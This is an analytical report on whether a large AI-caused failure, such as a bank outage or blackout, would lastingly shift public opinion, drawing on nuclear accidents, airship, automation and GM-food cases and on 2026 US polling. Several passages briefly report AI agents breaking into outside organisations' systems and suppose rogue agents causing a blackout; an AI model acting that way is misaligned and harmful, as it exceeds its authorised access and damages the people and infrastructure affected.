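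### The Hindenburg

The German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937, killing 35 of the 97 people on board and one member of the ground crew. Cinema audiences around the world watched newsreel footage of the disaster. National opinion polls had only just begun, and no survey seems to have measured attitudes to airships before and after the fire. The case therefore provides evidence about the airship industry but little evidence about public opinion.

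The airship industry was already in trouble before the Hindenburg burned in 1937. Britain had given up on large airships after the R101 crashed in 1930 and killed 48 people. The US Navy had lost the Akron in 1933, with 73 deaths, and the Macon in 1935. By 1937 only Germany ran a long-distance passenger service. Meanwhile, aeroplanes were improving quickly. Pan American started carrying passengers across the Pacific by flying boat in 1936 and across the Atlantic in 1939. The Atlantic crossing took little more than a day, compared with two or three days on the Hindenburg.

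The Hindenburg fire ended passenger airship service at once, but Michael Wooldridge overstates its effect when he says it ended interest in airships everywhere. Germany had another large airship almost ready, designed to use helium, which doesn't burn. The United States, which had nearly all the world's helium, refused to sell any after Germany annexed Austria in 1938. The US Navy flew more than a hundred smaller airships in the Second World War. The fire probably ended passenger service only a few years before aeroplanes would have.

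### Three Mile Island

The earliest technology disaster with good polling data is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, to which Geoffrey Hinton compared the attack on Hugging Face. One of the plant's reactors partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Nobody died, but about 140,000 people fled the area, according to Retro Report's *Nuclear Meltdowns Raised Fears but Growing Energy Needs May Outweigh Them*.

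The pollster Harris regularly asked Americans whether they favoured building more nuclear power plants. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, which compares more than forty polls, reports that supporters led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point just after it. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August, vanished again in the autumn when the official inquiry published its report, and stood at 12 points in January 1980. Public opinion may therefore not recover smoothly after a disaster, because an inquiry or a trial can revive the anger months later.

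Some of the shift against nuclear power came before the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1978, a Harris poll found for the first time that a majority of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own community, by 56% to 35%. Another pollster repeated the question just after the accident and got almost the same result. The share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only 2 points.

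The wording of poll questions affected the results more than the accident did. Resources found that opposition to new plants could vary by 40 points depending on how much assurance of safety a question gave. Between 67% and 75% of people approved of a temporary halt until safety questions were answered, but only 15% to 20% wanted to close every plant permanently. A poll taken the week after an AI disaster could easily find a large majority for pausing AI development and a small minority for banning it, and headlines could feature either result.

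The accident had very different effects on public opinion abroad. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports large increases in opposition in Canada and Sweden, little change in Japan and West Germany, and, if anything, a fall in France, although 76% of the French considered the accident serious or catastrophic. According to Renn's *Public responses to Chernobyl*, opinion in West Germany, France and Britain returned to its earlier level within a year, and the Iranian oil crisis contributed to the return in West Germany. In Spain and Italy, where many people had no settled view, opinion turned against nuclear power and remained opposed. Renn argues that people who have committed to a view are less swayed by later bad news, whereas an accident gives the undecided a reason to choose a side.

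Researchers disagree about the longer-term effect in the United States. The American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* argues that Three Mile Island made Americans ambivalent and that Chernobyl then turned most of them into lasting opponents, with 60% opposing new plants by March 1999. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that the sociologist Eugene Rosa, who analysed 26 years of polls, found that opposition grew mainly in the early 1980s, along with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. Renn's figures fit Rosa's account better, since he puts the increase in American opposition after Chernobyl at only about 5 points. If Rosa is right, much of the shift that people attribute to the two accidents came from fear of nuclear weapons.

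US orders for nuclear reactors fell sharply before 1979. Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974 and only 4 in 1975, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. They ordered 2 in 1978 and none in the 25 years after that. Before 1979 they had cancelled 53 reactors, or 43% of all the reactors they would ever cancel. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* reports that utilities put off about half of their nuclear projects in the second half of 1974 because money was tight and they expected people to use less electricity.

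Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, give several reasons why orders for nuclear plants fell. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by only about 3% a year after the oil shocks. Utilities normally aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates then reached about 20%, which made it extremely expensive to finance a power station that takes a decade to build. Koomey and Hultman accept that new rules after the accident raised costs and delayed plants under construction, but they think the other causes mattered more.

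In their working paper *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the Three Mile Island accident turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the US reactor fleet. But the fleet grew from 69 reactors at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, as utilities finished plants they had already started. The accident may well have helped keep new orders at zero once demand recovered, but it can't explain why orders had fallen from 42 to 2 before it happened.

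### Chernobyl

Chernobyl is a much better example of a disaster that changed minds. The reactor exploded in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material over most of Europe. *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988) puts the immediate deaths at 31 and cites estimates of zero to 28,000 later cancer deaths.

Hohenemser and Renn compared polls from 11 countries taken just before the Chernobyl accident, just after it and a year later. Opposition to nuclear power rose in every country, by about 30 percentage points in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia, 12 in France and 6 in the United States. It rose most where people received the most radiation. The correlation between a country's average dose and the increase in opposition was 0.82 just after the accident and 0.79 a year later, so dose statistically accounts for roughly two thirds of the variation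 in that increase. They conclude that the public response was surprisingly rational.

That conclusion is tentative because the data covered only a few countries, the polls asked somewhat different questions, and a correlation between national averages doesn't show that the people who received the most radiation changed their minds. Governments in badly affected countries also told people to wash vegetables and keep children indoors, which might have frightened them whatever the dose. Still, the result suggests that an accident has a larger and longer-lasting effect on the people it touches directly. This makes a blackout more plausible as a turning point, because it would directly affect everyone who lost power.

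The best way to track individual opinions is a panel, in which researchers question the same people several times. For *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989), Verplanken ran a panel in the Netherlands that happened to start two months before the accident. Attitudes were more hostile one month after the accident and had softened five months later. But at the end of 1987, a year and seven months after the accident, they were more hostile than at any earlier point in the study. If the study had stopped after six months, the effect would have appeared to be fading. Wiegman, Gutteling and Cadet (1995) report that about 60% of the Dutch had a negative attitude to large-scale nuclear power throughout 1986 to 1993.

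Verplanken also found only a weak relationship between how much people said their views had changed and how much they actually had. After Three Mile Island, 42% of Americans told one pollster that the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. The Dutch result suggests that such answers are poor evidence of a real change, and the same will be true of polls that ask whether an outage changed people's opinion of AI.

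Chernobyl's effect on the nuclear industry varied as much as its effect on opinion. Italians voted in a 1987 referendum for measures that led to the closure of all the country's nuclear plants, one of the results listed in AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023). Austrians had voted in 1978, before the accident, not to open their only plant, and Swedes had voted in 1980 for an eventual phase-out. A Worldwatch report cited by the Los Angeles Times (1987) nonetheless counted both countries, along with the Philippines, as having abandoned nuclear power since the accident. Swedish governments later dropped the phase-out, and the country was still running six reactors in 2026. France, which got about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, kept building reactors.

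### How much of the shift lasted

The polls before and after these two accidents allow a rough calculation of how much of the initial shift remained about a year later.

| Accident and measure | Before | Just after | About a year later | Share of the shift remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island: US supporters' lead over opponents | 26 points | 1 point | 12 points | 56% |
| Three Mile Island: Americans who wanted nuclear operations cut back until rules were stricter | 40% (1976) | 66% | 55% (1980) | 58% |
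| Chernobyl: West Germans in favour of nuclear power | 52% (1982) | 29% | Just under 39% | About 60% |
| Chernobyl: Yugoslavs opposed to nuclear power | 42% | 78% | 66% | 67% |
| Chernobyl: increase in opposition across 11 countries | – | – | – | Almost half |

The first row comes from Resources, the second from Gallup, the third from Renn, and the last two from Hohenemser and Renn. In two rows the first poll was taken several years before the accident, so some of the lasting change may have come before it. The table leaves out the countries where Three Mile Island had no effect after a year.

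With those reservations, a reasonable guess is that when an accident frightens people badly, about half of the resulting shift in opinion remains after a year. If an AI disaster reduced support for AI by 20 points, perhaps 10 of those points would still be missing a year later. Changes after the first year are harder to predict. Poortinga (2014) lists three competing accounts in the research, in which opinion quickly returns to normal, changes permanently, or drifts back as people stop paying attention. The nuclear cases include examples of all three.

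### Fukushima and Germany's exit

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. People often cite Germany's response as the clearest case of an accident that ended the use of a technology. IPS Journal uses it to warn AI companies that public distrust "can derail an entire technology" in a crisis.

Germany had decided to leave nuclear power long before the Fukushima accident. A government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 that would have closed the last reactors in the early 2020s. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in autumn 2010, despite strong protest, and reversed itself within months of the accident. It closed eight of the 17 reactors in 2011, and the last three shut down in April 2023. The accident therefore led the government to return to a plan that a large movement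 and an established party had spent decades fighting for.

After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, the Japanese public's trust in nuclear safety and regulation fell sharply, but attitudes in Britain, thousands of kilometres away, didn't change significantly. Researchers from Cardiff and Japan found this by comparing national surveys from 2005 to 2011, according to UKERC's *Survey into public perceptions of nuclear energy*. About a third of British people still favoured nuclear power. The British government had been planning new reactors before the accident and approved one in 2016.

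Radiation can't explain the difference between Germany and Britain, since neither received a meaningful dose. In *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, Bauer and colleagues used polls from more than 23 countries between 1996 and 2016 to test whether the accident and objective facts about each country determine how far opinion moves. Apart from a country's dependence on nuclear power, these facts explained little. They propose instead that each public's response depends on its earlier arguments about nuclear power and its memory of them. This fits Germany and Britain well, but a theory based on national memory would be hard to use for prediction.

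Public support for nuclear power also recovered after the 2011 Fukushima accident in places where the industry did not. In February 2023, the newspaper Asahi Shimbun found for the first time since the accident that a majority of Japanese people, 51%, favoured restarting reactors. By early 2026, utilities had restarted about 15 of the 54 reactors they had before it. In Germany, 59% told the broadcaster ARD in April 2023 that closing the last plants was wrong, but the plants closed anyway. A temporary shift in opinion can therefore have permanent effects if it lasts long enough for a government to do something difficult to reverse.

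American support for nuclear power fell later, and possibly for other reasons. It dropped from a peak of 62% in 2010 to 44% by 2016, which Gallup attributed mostly to cheap oil and gas, and was back at 61% in 2025. Congress passed a law in 2024 to make reactor licensing more efficient, and President Trump signed further orders on nuclear power in May 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

### Driverless cars and the Boeing 737 MAX

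Nuclear power differs from AI in many ways, and three accidents involving automated control are closer comparisons.

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Herzberg's death is a clearer test of the fourth link than the November outages because AI caused it under the narrow reading and the public learned of the software's part in it within days.

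The motoring organisation AAA found in early 2017 that 78% of US drivers would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The figure fell to 63% in late 2017, rose to 73% in April 2018, a month after Herzberg's death, and was 71% in early 2019. Both later figures were below the early 2017 level, so they are weak evidence that her death caused a lasting shift in opinion. Uber suspended its tests for nine months and sold its driverless car business in 2020, but competitors kept going.

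In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because the company had not been open with regulators about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis at the end of 2024. In AAA's surveys, 68% of respondents were afraid of self-driving cars in the January before the accident and 66% in the January after it.

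Cruise collapsed after a frightening accident, but its main competitor, Waymo, grew while using much the same technology in the same city. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, went from roughly 10,000 paid rides a week in mid-2023 to about 400,000 by early 2026. Customers and regulators evidently blamed Cruise rather than driverless cars in general. If one company's AI agent wiped a bank's records, other AI companies would no doubt hope that people blamed only that company.

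Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The software followed fixed rules, so this was not an AI failure, but it was a clear case of automation killing people. Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months in the United States, and the crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Many passengers told pollsters that they would avoid the plane. Yet US airlines carried a record number of people in 2019, and airlines kept ordering the 737 MAX after it returned to service. People lost trust in Boeing and its regulator but did not turn against air travel or automated flight controls.

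### Genetically modified food and Sputnik

Trust in genetically modified food collapsed in Europe without any accident involving it. According to AI Impacts, campaigners instead used mad cow disease, which British people caught from beef and which had nothing to do with genetic modification, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which harmed nobody. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose by more than 10 points in many European countries. Supermarkets removed the products, and the European Union stopped approving new ones until 2004. Most EU countries still don't grow genetically modified crops.

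British officials had assured the public that beef was safe, so when it turned out not to be, people also doubted what officials said about other food. An outage that AI did not cause could damage trust in AI in the same way, particularly if a company had first denied there was a problem. The beef case is also the best historical support for Gary Marcus's view that a backlash can happen without a disaster.

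American opinion of genetically modified food fell too, though perhaps less than it seems. IPS Journal reports that 37% of Americans considered it safe in 2014 and 27% in 2020. About a third of people in the later survey chose an option saying they didn't know enough to answer, so the two figures are not really comparable. Even so, more than 90% of American maize and soybeans are genetically modified. Most Americans ate the ingredients without noticing them, whereas Europeans could see the label and buy something else.

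A shock can also speed a technology up. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, Americans feared that Soviet rockets could carry nuclear warheads, but they didn't turn against rockets. Within a year Congress had created NASA and passed a large education bill, and the National Science Foundation's budget roughly tripled by 1959. The shock came from a rival's success, which makes it a good match for a blackout that officials attribute to another country's AI, though not a close one for a failed bank. The tool behind the South Korean bank attacks was Chinese, and a similar attack on the United States could persuade voters that American companies need to develop AI faster.

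### The disasters that changed little

People remember the Hindenburg and Chernobyl partly because of what followed, so a list of famous disasters makes it look as though disasters usually change public opinion. Statisticians call this selecting on the outcome. To judge the claim about AI, we need to know how often a large failure turns the public against a technology, but the list shows only that when a technology fell from favour, people could usually name a disaster.

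Studying only the failures people remember can greatly overstate how often failures turn the public against a technology. Suppose that five of 100 large technological failures did so, and that people remember all five but only five of the other 95. Someone who studies the ten remembered cases will find a rate of 50%, when the true rate is 5%.

In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale in northern England caught fire and released radioactive material over the surrounding farms. The accident is now largely forgotten, but Hohenemser and Renn call it the worst nuclear accident before Chernobyl, which released about 10,000 times as much. The government poured away milk from the farms, kept most of the official report secret and went on building reactors, with little public protest. Britain had hardly any anti-nuclear power movement at the time to make use of the accident.

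Larger disasters have had less effect. The Banqiao dam in China collapsed in 1975 and killed tens of thousands of people, but China later built the largest hydroelectric dam in the world. A gas leak from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people in 1984. The leak led to new safety laws in India and the United States, but not to a lasting public rejection of industrial chemicals. China's censorship makes Banqiao a weak comparison for a democracy, but Bhopal was prominently reported around the world. AI Impacts also lists the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, which led to some attempts to ban risky virus research but no significant change of policy.

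The 2003 blackout and the CrowdStrike outage resemble the predicted AI failure more than an airship fire does, and neither turned people against electricity grids or security software. Those who expect a backlash against AI can correctly point out that there was no large campaign against either technology, and that people cannot do without a grid. The circumstances of a disaster may therefore matter as well as its size.

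This list has its own bias because it contains only failures that people still remember. An unbiased estimate would need a record of all large failures, with opinion polls from before and after each one, and nobody seems to have compiled such a record.

### What separates the two groups

Whether a disaster causes a lasting setback might depend on the number of deaths, how much dread the technology inspires, whether people have a substitute for it, whether an organised movement already opposes it, and whether the technology was already in decline. Dread here means fear of a harm that people can't see or control, such as radiation.

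The table scores each feature from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). For deaths, 1 means fewer than 100 or a disputed number, and 2 means at least 100, counting credible estimates of later deaths.

| Case | Deaths | Dread | Substitute | Organised opposition | Existing decline | Total | Lasting setback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindenburg | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Three Mile Island, US | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Yes, mostly from other causes |
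| Chernobyl, Italy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | Yes |
| Chernobyl, France | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | No |
| Fukushima, Germany | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| Fukushima, Britain | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | No |
| Genetically modified food, Europe | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| Uber and Cruise, US | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | No |
| *AI-caused bank outage* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | ? |
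| *AI-caused long blackout* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | ? |

The scores are rough judgements, and they are easy to fit to outcomes that are already known. The totals also weight every feature equally, and there is no evidence for doing so. The most informative rows are the pairs that show two countries reacting to the same accident. Italy and France both reacted to Chernobyl, and Germany and Britain to Fukushima, so deaths and dread can't explain why their policies differed. Substitutes, organised opposition and an existing decline might explain it. Deaths alone predict very little, since Three Mile Island killed nobody and the 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

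A long bank outage caused by AI scores 4, which puts it with the disasters that changed little. It would probably kill few people, if any. Losing access to money is frightening, but most people would expect to get it back. They would feel more dread if their balances had disappeared. The outage scores 1 for substitutes because a bank can return to older fraud rules fairly easily, though programmers who depend on AI tools would find it harder to give them up. Opposition to AI is growing, but it is divided among people who worry about jobs, data centres or human extinction, and it has no equivalent of the German Greens.

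The AI industry is still growing, whereas nuclear power was already in decline by 1979, a difference the score for existing decline does not capture. By then, Americans were turning against new reactors, and utilities had almost stopped ordering them. Opinion of AI has also been falling, but companies are still investing hundreds of billions of dollars in it, according to IPS Journal. An accident that would ruin an industry already in decline might therefore only slow AI development.

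A long blackout scores 6, the same as the Hindenburg and genetically modified food. Its score differs from the bank outage's only because of deaths. The Texas power failures of February 2021 happened during a severe freeze, and the state attributed 246 deaths to that freeze. A winter blackout across a larger area could kill more people. If rogue AI agents caused the blackout and nobody could say whether they would strike again, dread would also score 2, raising the total to 7. But if investigators blamed a hostile government, the public would direct much of its fear at that government, and the response could be more like the one to Sputnik.

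## Measuring whether opinion about AI has shifted

More Americans were negative than positive about AI in 2026, before it had caused a large failure at any bank or utility. To satisfy the fourth link, a failure would have to push opinion lower than the existing trend would have, and keep it there for months. Detecting that would depend largely on what pollsters had asked before the failure.

### The starting point

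The most useful series is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Pew, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asks a large panel of randomly recruited US adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel, and offers three answers.

| Interviews | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
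|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 question was worded slightly differently, but the answers barely changed the following year. Concern then rose by 14 points in less than eight months. During those months, ChatGPT became widely used and prominent researchers warned publicly about AI, but there was no AI disaster. Concern has since stayed between 50% and 52%.

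That flat line combines age groups that moved in opposite directions. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that between 2023 and 2026 concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% answered "more harm" in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Opinion of AI improved after 2023 and then returned to about its 2023 level, but comparing only 2025 and 2026 would suggest that the public was turning against AI.

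A third pollster, Quinnipiac University, found a clearer decline in opinion of AI. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans polled in March 2026 said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Quinnipiac's own release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adds that people were using AI more as their views of it soured.

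Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys that recruited people at random. They come from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Ipsos and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes the Ipsos poll. The table uses Annenberg's earlier wave, from February and March.

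| Pollster, 2026 | Sample | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 1,330 | 42% | 32% | 17% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% | – | 34% |
| Gallup, 4–11 May | 3,270 | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | 57% | – | 42% |

All five polls found more negative answers than positive ones, but the positive share ranges from 9% to 42%. Most of that range probably comes from the wording, since many people choose a middle answer when a pollster offers one. Comparing Gallup's 39% from May with Ipsos's 57% from October would show an alarming 18-point rise in negative answers, but the rise would be meaningless because the questions were worded differently.

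Questions about speed have the same problem. Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the summer's disclosures about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59% said so in a Fox News poll in January. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. The October AP-NORC result is therefore not clear evidence of a reaction to the disclosures: 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

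Three weeks after the poll that found 71% agreement, YouGov asked what it called a similar question. Agreement was lower in every political group, falling from 77% to 71% among Democrats and from 69% to 59% among Independents (YouGov, 2026). No event in those weeks obviously explains the fall. The later question probably let people say they weren't sure, because its reported answers leave out roughly a tenth of people, while the earlier answers add up to 100%. If agreement had risen by that much after an outage, the change would have made headlines.

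There is much less evidence from outside the United States. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States. This single comparison can't show a trend, but it suggests that a failure could change more minds in some of those countries, because fewer people there are worried to begin with.

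### What could still turn

The phrase "turn against AI" can refer to at least four different changes, and some have more room to happen than others.

The direction of opinion is the side people take. Only 9% of Americans in Pew's survey were mainly excited about AI, so few enthusiasts are left who could turn against it. The 37% who were equally concerned and excited are more important to track. After Three Mile Island, opinion moved most durably in countries where many people had no settled view, and opinion in a group this large could also shift durably. Pew's question also understates goodwill towards AI, since half of Americans in the Ipsos poll said AI was good for them personally.

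Intensity is how strongly people hold their view. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. Most strong opinion is therefore already negative, but more than four in five Americans don't hold a strong opinion. A failure could double the 17% without changing the total share who call AI bad. Politicians might notice that more than a small change in how many people see AI as good or bad, because people with strong feelings are more likely to write letters, protest and vote on an issue.

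Salience is how much weight people give AI compared with other issues. Pollsters usually measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country, without suggesting answers. None of the questions above does this. Someone can tell Pew that AI worries them and then vote entirely on the price of food. A blackout would probably raise salience before it changed the direction of opinion, because people can pay more attention to AI without revising their judgement of it. The rise in salience is also likely to fade before any change in direction does.

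Support for particular policies is the hardest of the four to interpret, because people readily endorse goals that require no sacrifice from them. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That share can hardly rise much further, and people can hold this view without supporting a pause, a licence or a tax. About two thirds of Americans in the Ipsos poll opposed new data centres, which is a more concrete position. Support for a temporary halt to AI development could still jump, as support for cutting back nuclear operations did after Three Mile Island.

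People's use of AI can differ from their stated opinions of it. Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It* (2026) compares the 52% in Pew's survey who were more concerned than excited about AI with a Gallup finding that 52% of workers used AI at work at least a few times a year. Daily use at work had risen from 4% in 2023 to 15%. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 27% of Americans use AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision on a loan without human supervision. Rutgers did not use a random sample, so its exact percentages are less reliable than Pew's. Still, a bank that let an AI agent make such decisions would be doing something most of its customers already opposed, and they could easily be persuaded to blame the agent if it failed.

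### How to detect a shift

A poll can show a change in opinion only if the same pollster asks the same question in the same way before and after the event. The pollster must ask again months later, because the fourth link requires a lasting shift. Even then, some of the difference between two polls is due to chance, because each reached different people.

Suppose a share *p*₁ of *n*₁ people give an answer before an event, and a share *p*₂ of *n*₂ different people give it afterwards. If opinion hasn't changed, the two shares will differ by less than this amount 95% of the time:

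1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

With 1,000 people in each poll and both answers near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.00025 + 0.00025), or about 0.0224. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 4.4 percentage points. If distrust of AI rises from 50% in October to 54% in December, the change could be sampling error alone. To detect a change of 2 points, each poll would need about 4,800 people.

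The 4.4-point threshold is a little optimistic, for two reasons. First, pollsters weight their answers to match the population, which adds error. A simple random sample of 3,488 people would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points, but Pew reports 1.8, so its weighted sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 3,000. Second, a true shift of exactly 4.4 points would pass the test only about half the time, because sampling error is as likely to shrink the measured shift as to enlarge it. The true shift has to be about 6.3 points for two polls of 1,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

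Changes in opinion are harder to detect within subgroups. Annenberg's February–March survey included 222 people under 30. Between two surveys with that many young respondents, a change of less than about 9 points could be chance, so it would not by itself show that young people have turned against AI.

Opinion may also have been changing before the event. In an invented example, 50% of people are negative about AI six months before a bank failure, 53% just before it, 61% a week after and 58% six months after. The share rises 8 points in the first week and is still up 5 points after six months. But it had already risen 3 points in the six months before the failure, and at that rate it would have reached 56% anyway. That leaves only 2 points that could be due to the failure.

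Those 2 points are well within sampling error. The calculation uses three polls and counts one of them twice, so with 1,000 people in each poll, the threshold for detecting a change rises from 4.4 points to 7.6. If about half of a shift lasts a year, as the nuclear cases suggest, a disaster would have to move opinion by about 15 points at first for this method to clearly detect what remained a year later. Larger samples would help. Interviewing the same people each time would also help, because a person's earlier answer is a much better comparison than a stranger's.

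Roser left out polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be badly biased. In his most extreme example, 20% of young Americans in an opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, against 3% when Pew asked a random sample. Opt-in polls can still measure a change in opinion if their bias stays constant, because it cancels out when one figure is subtracted from the other, but an outage could alter the bias by changing who answers.

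### The disclosures of July to September

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations. Few of the polls can show how these disclosures affected opinion. Pew published findings in August and September, but it did the interviews in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so the findings don't reflect reactions to the disclosures. Annenberg's second wave of interviews ended on 19 July, before most of the disclosures. Both organisations' results are good baselines for their next polls.

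Most polls taken after the disclosures have no matching poll from before. In September, 38% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. A few weeks later, 33% in the Ipsos poll saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI. These results don't conflict, because Quinnipiac's combined 73% includes people who are only somewhat concerned, while the Ipsos figure counts people who think the risk is high. Neither poll shows whether fear had grown since June.

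YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, is more direct. The rapid rise in concern reported in its title is some evidence that the disclosures and warnings mattered. But a tracking survey that the Harris Poll runs with the nonprofit Just Capital found that people's rating of AI's effect to date did not worsen between August and October. YouGov also found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks very serious.

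The YouGov and Harris results may both be right. The agents' break-ins gave people a reason to expect trouble, but most Americans had not suffered from them and so had little reason to change their judgement of what AI had done so far. The Harris series also starts in August, so it would miss any change in July. Most likely, the disclosures raised fear of future harm by an unknown amount and had little effect on how people judged AI's record. That would be a modest result for three months of alarming news, but none of the incidents cut off anyone's electricity or stopped their bank card from working.

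### The November outages

Two polls followed the outages of 12 to 17 November. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) reports that 65% of Americans were very or somewhat worried about major cyberattacks on US computer systems, including 27% who were very worried. YouGov interviewed respondents between 20 and 23 November.

The other poll, Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, measured blame among 1,050 likely voters on 18, 19 and 22 November. Of these, 46% thought the outages were part of a coordinated cyberattack on US infrastructure, 28% thought they were a coincidence and 26% weren't sure. By then the Homeland Security Secretary had said he was 98% certain that there had been no cyberattack.

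This poll is the best evidence so far of what the public believed, rather than what headlines and officials said, and it counts somewhat against the third link. The largest group, 46%, blamed an attacker. The published results show no option for AI, so some of that group may have been thinking of an attack by AI agents, and some of the unsure may have suspected a faulty AI system. But the poll doesn't support the idea that people's first instinct was to blame AI. Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* argues that a sceptical public was quick to blame it, but also cites reports that bots had spread theories about AI on social media. If those reports are right, social media was a poor guide to what people thought that week.

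People had little evidence for judging whether AI caused the outages. The Homeland Security Secretary had passed on a contact's theory that it did, but offered no evidence. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) describes only one outage, at the National Security Agency, as explicitly and publicly tied to AI. The Director of National Intelligence said the agency had been patching a flaw that researchers found with heavy help from AI.

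Neither poll can show whether the outages changed anyone's opinion of AI, because neither repeats an earlier question about it. The same is true of a survey by NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, after the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. It found that 62% of respondents were more concerned about the stability and security of critical infrastructure. But people are bad at reporting how much their views have changed, as the Dutch panel on nuclear power showed, so this answer is weak evidence of a change without an earlier measurement. The survey is more useful on blame. Two thirds of respondents held Microsoft at least somewhat responsible for an outage that began with another company's faulty update, though some of NetChoice's members compete with Microsoft.

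The Ipsos poll is a good baseline for November because its interviews ended a month before the first outage. If Ipsos asks 2,545 people the same question again, the share calling AI bad for society would have to rise from 57% to about 60% for the change to exceed sampling error. That rise would also reflect everything else that had happened since mid-October.

### Jobs, electricity bills and data centres

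Some people think the search for a decisive disaster is a distraction, because ordinary harms are already turning the public against AI. They argue that people dislike AI because it threatens their jobs, raises their electricity bills and brings data centres to their area, and that this dislike will continue whether or not a disaster happens.

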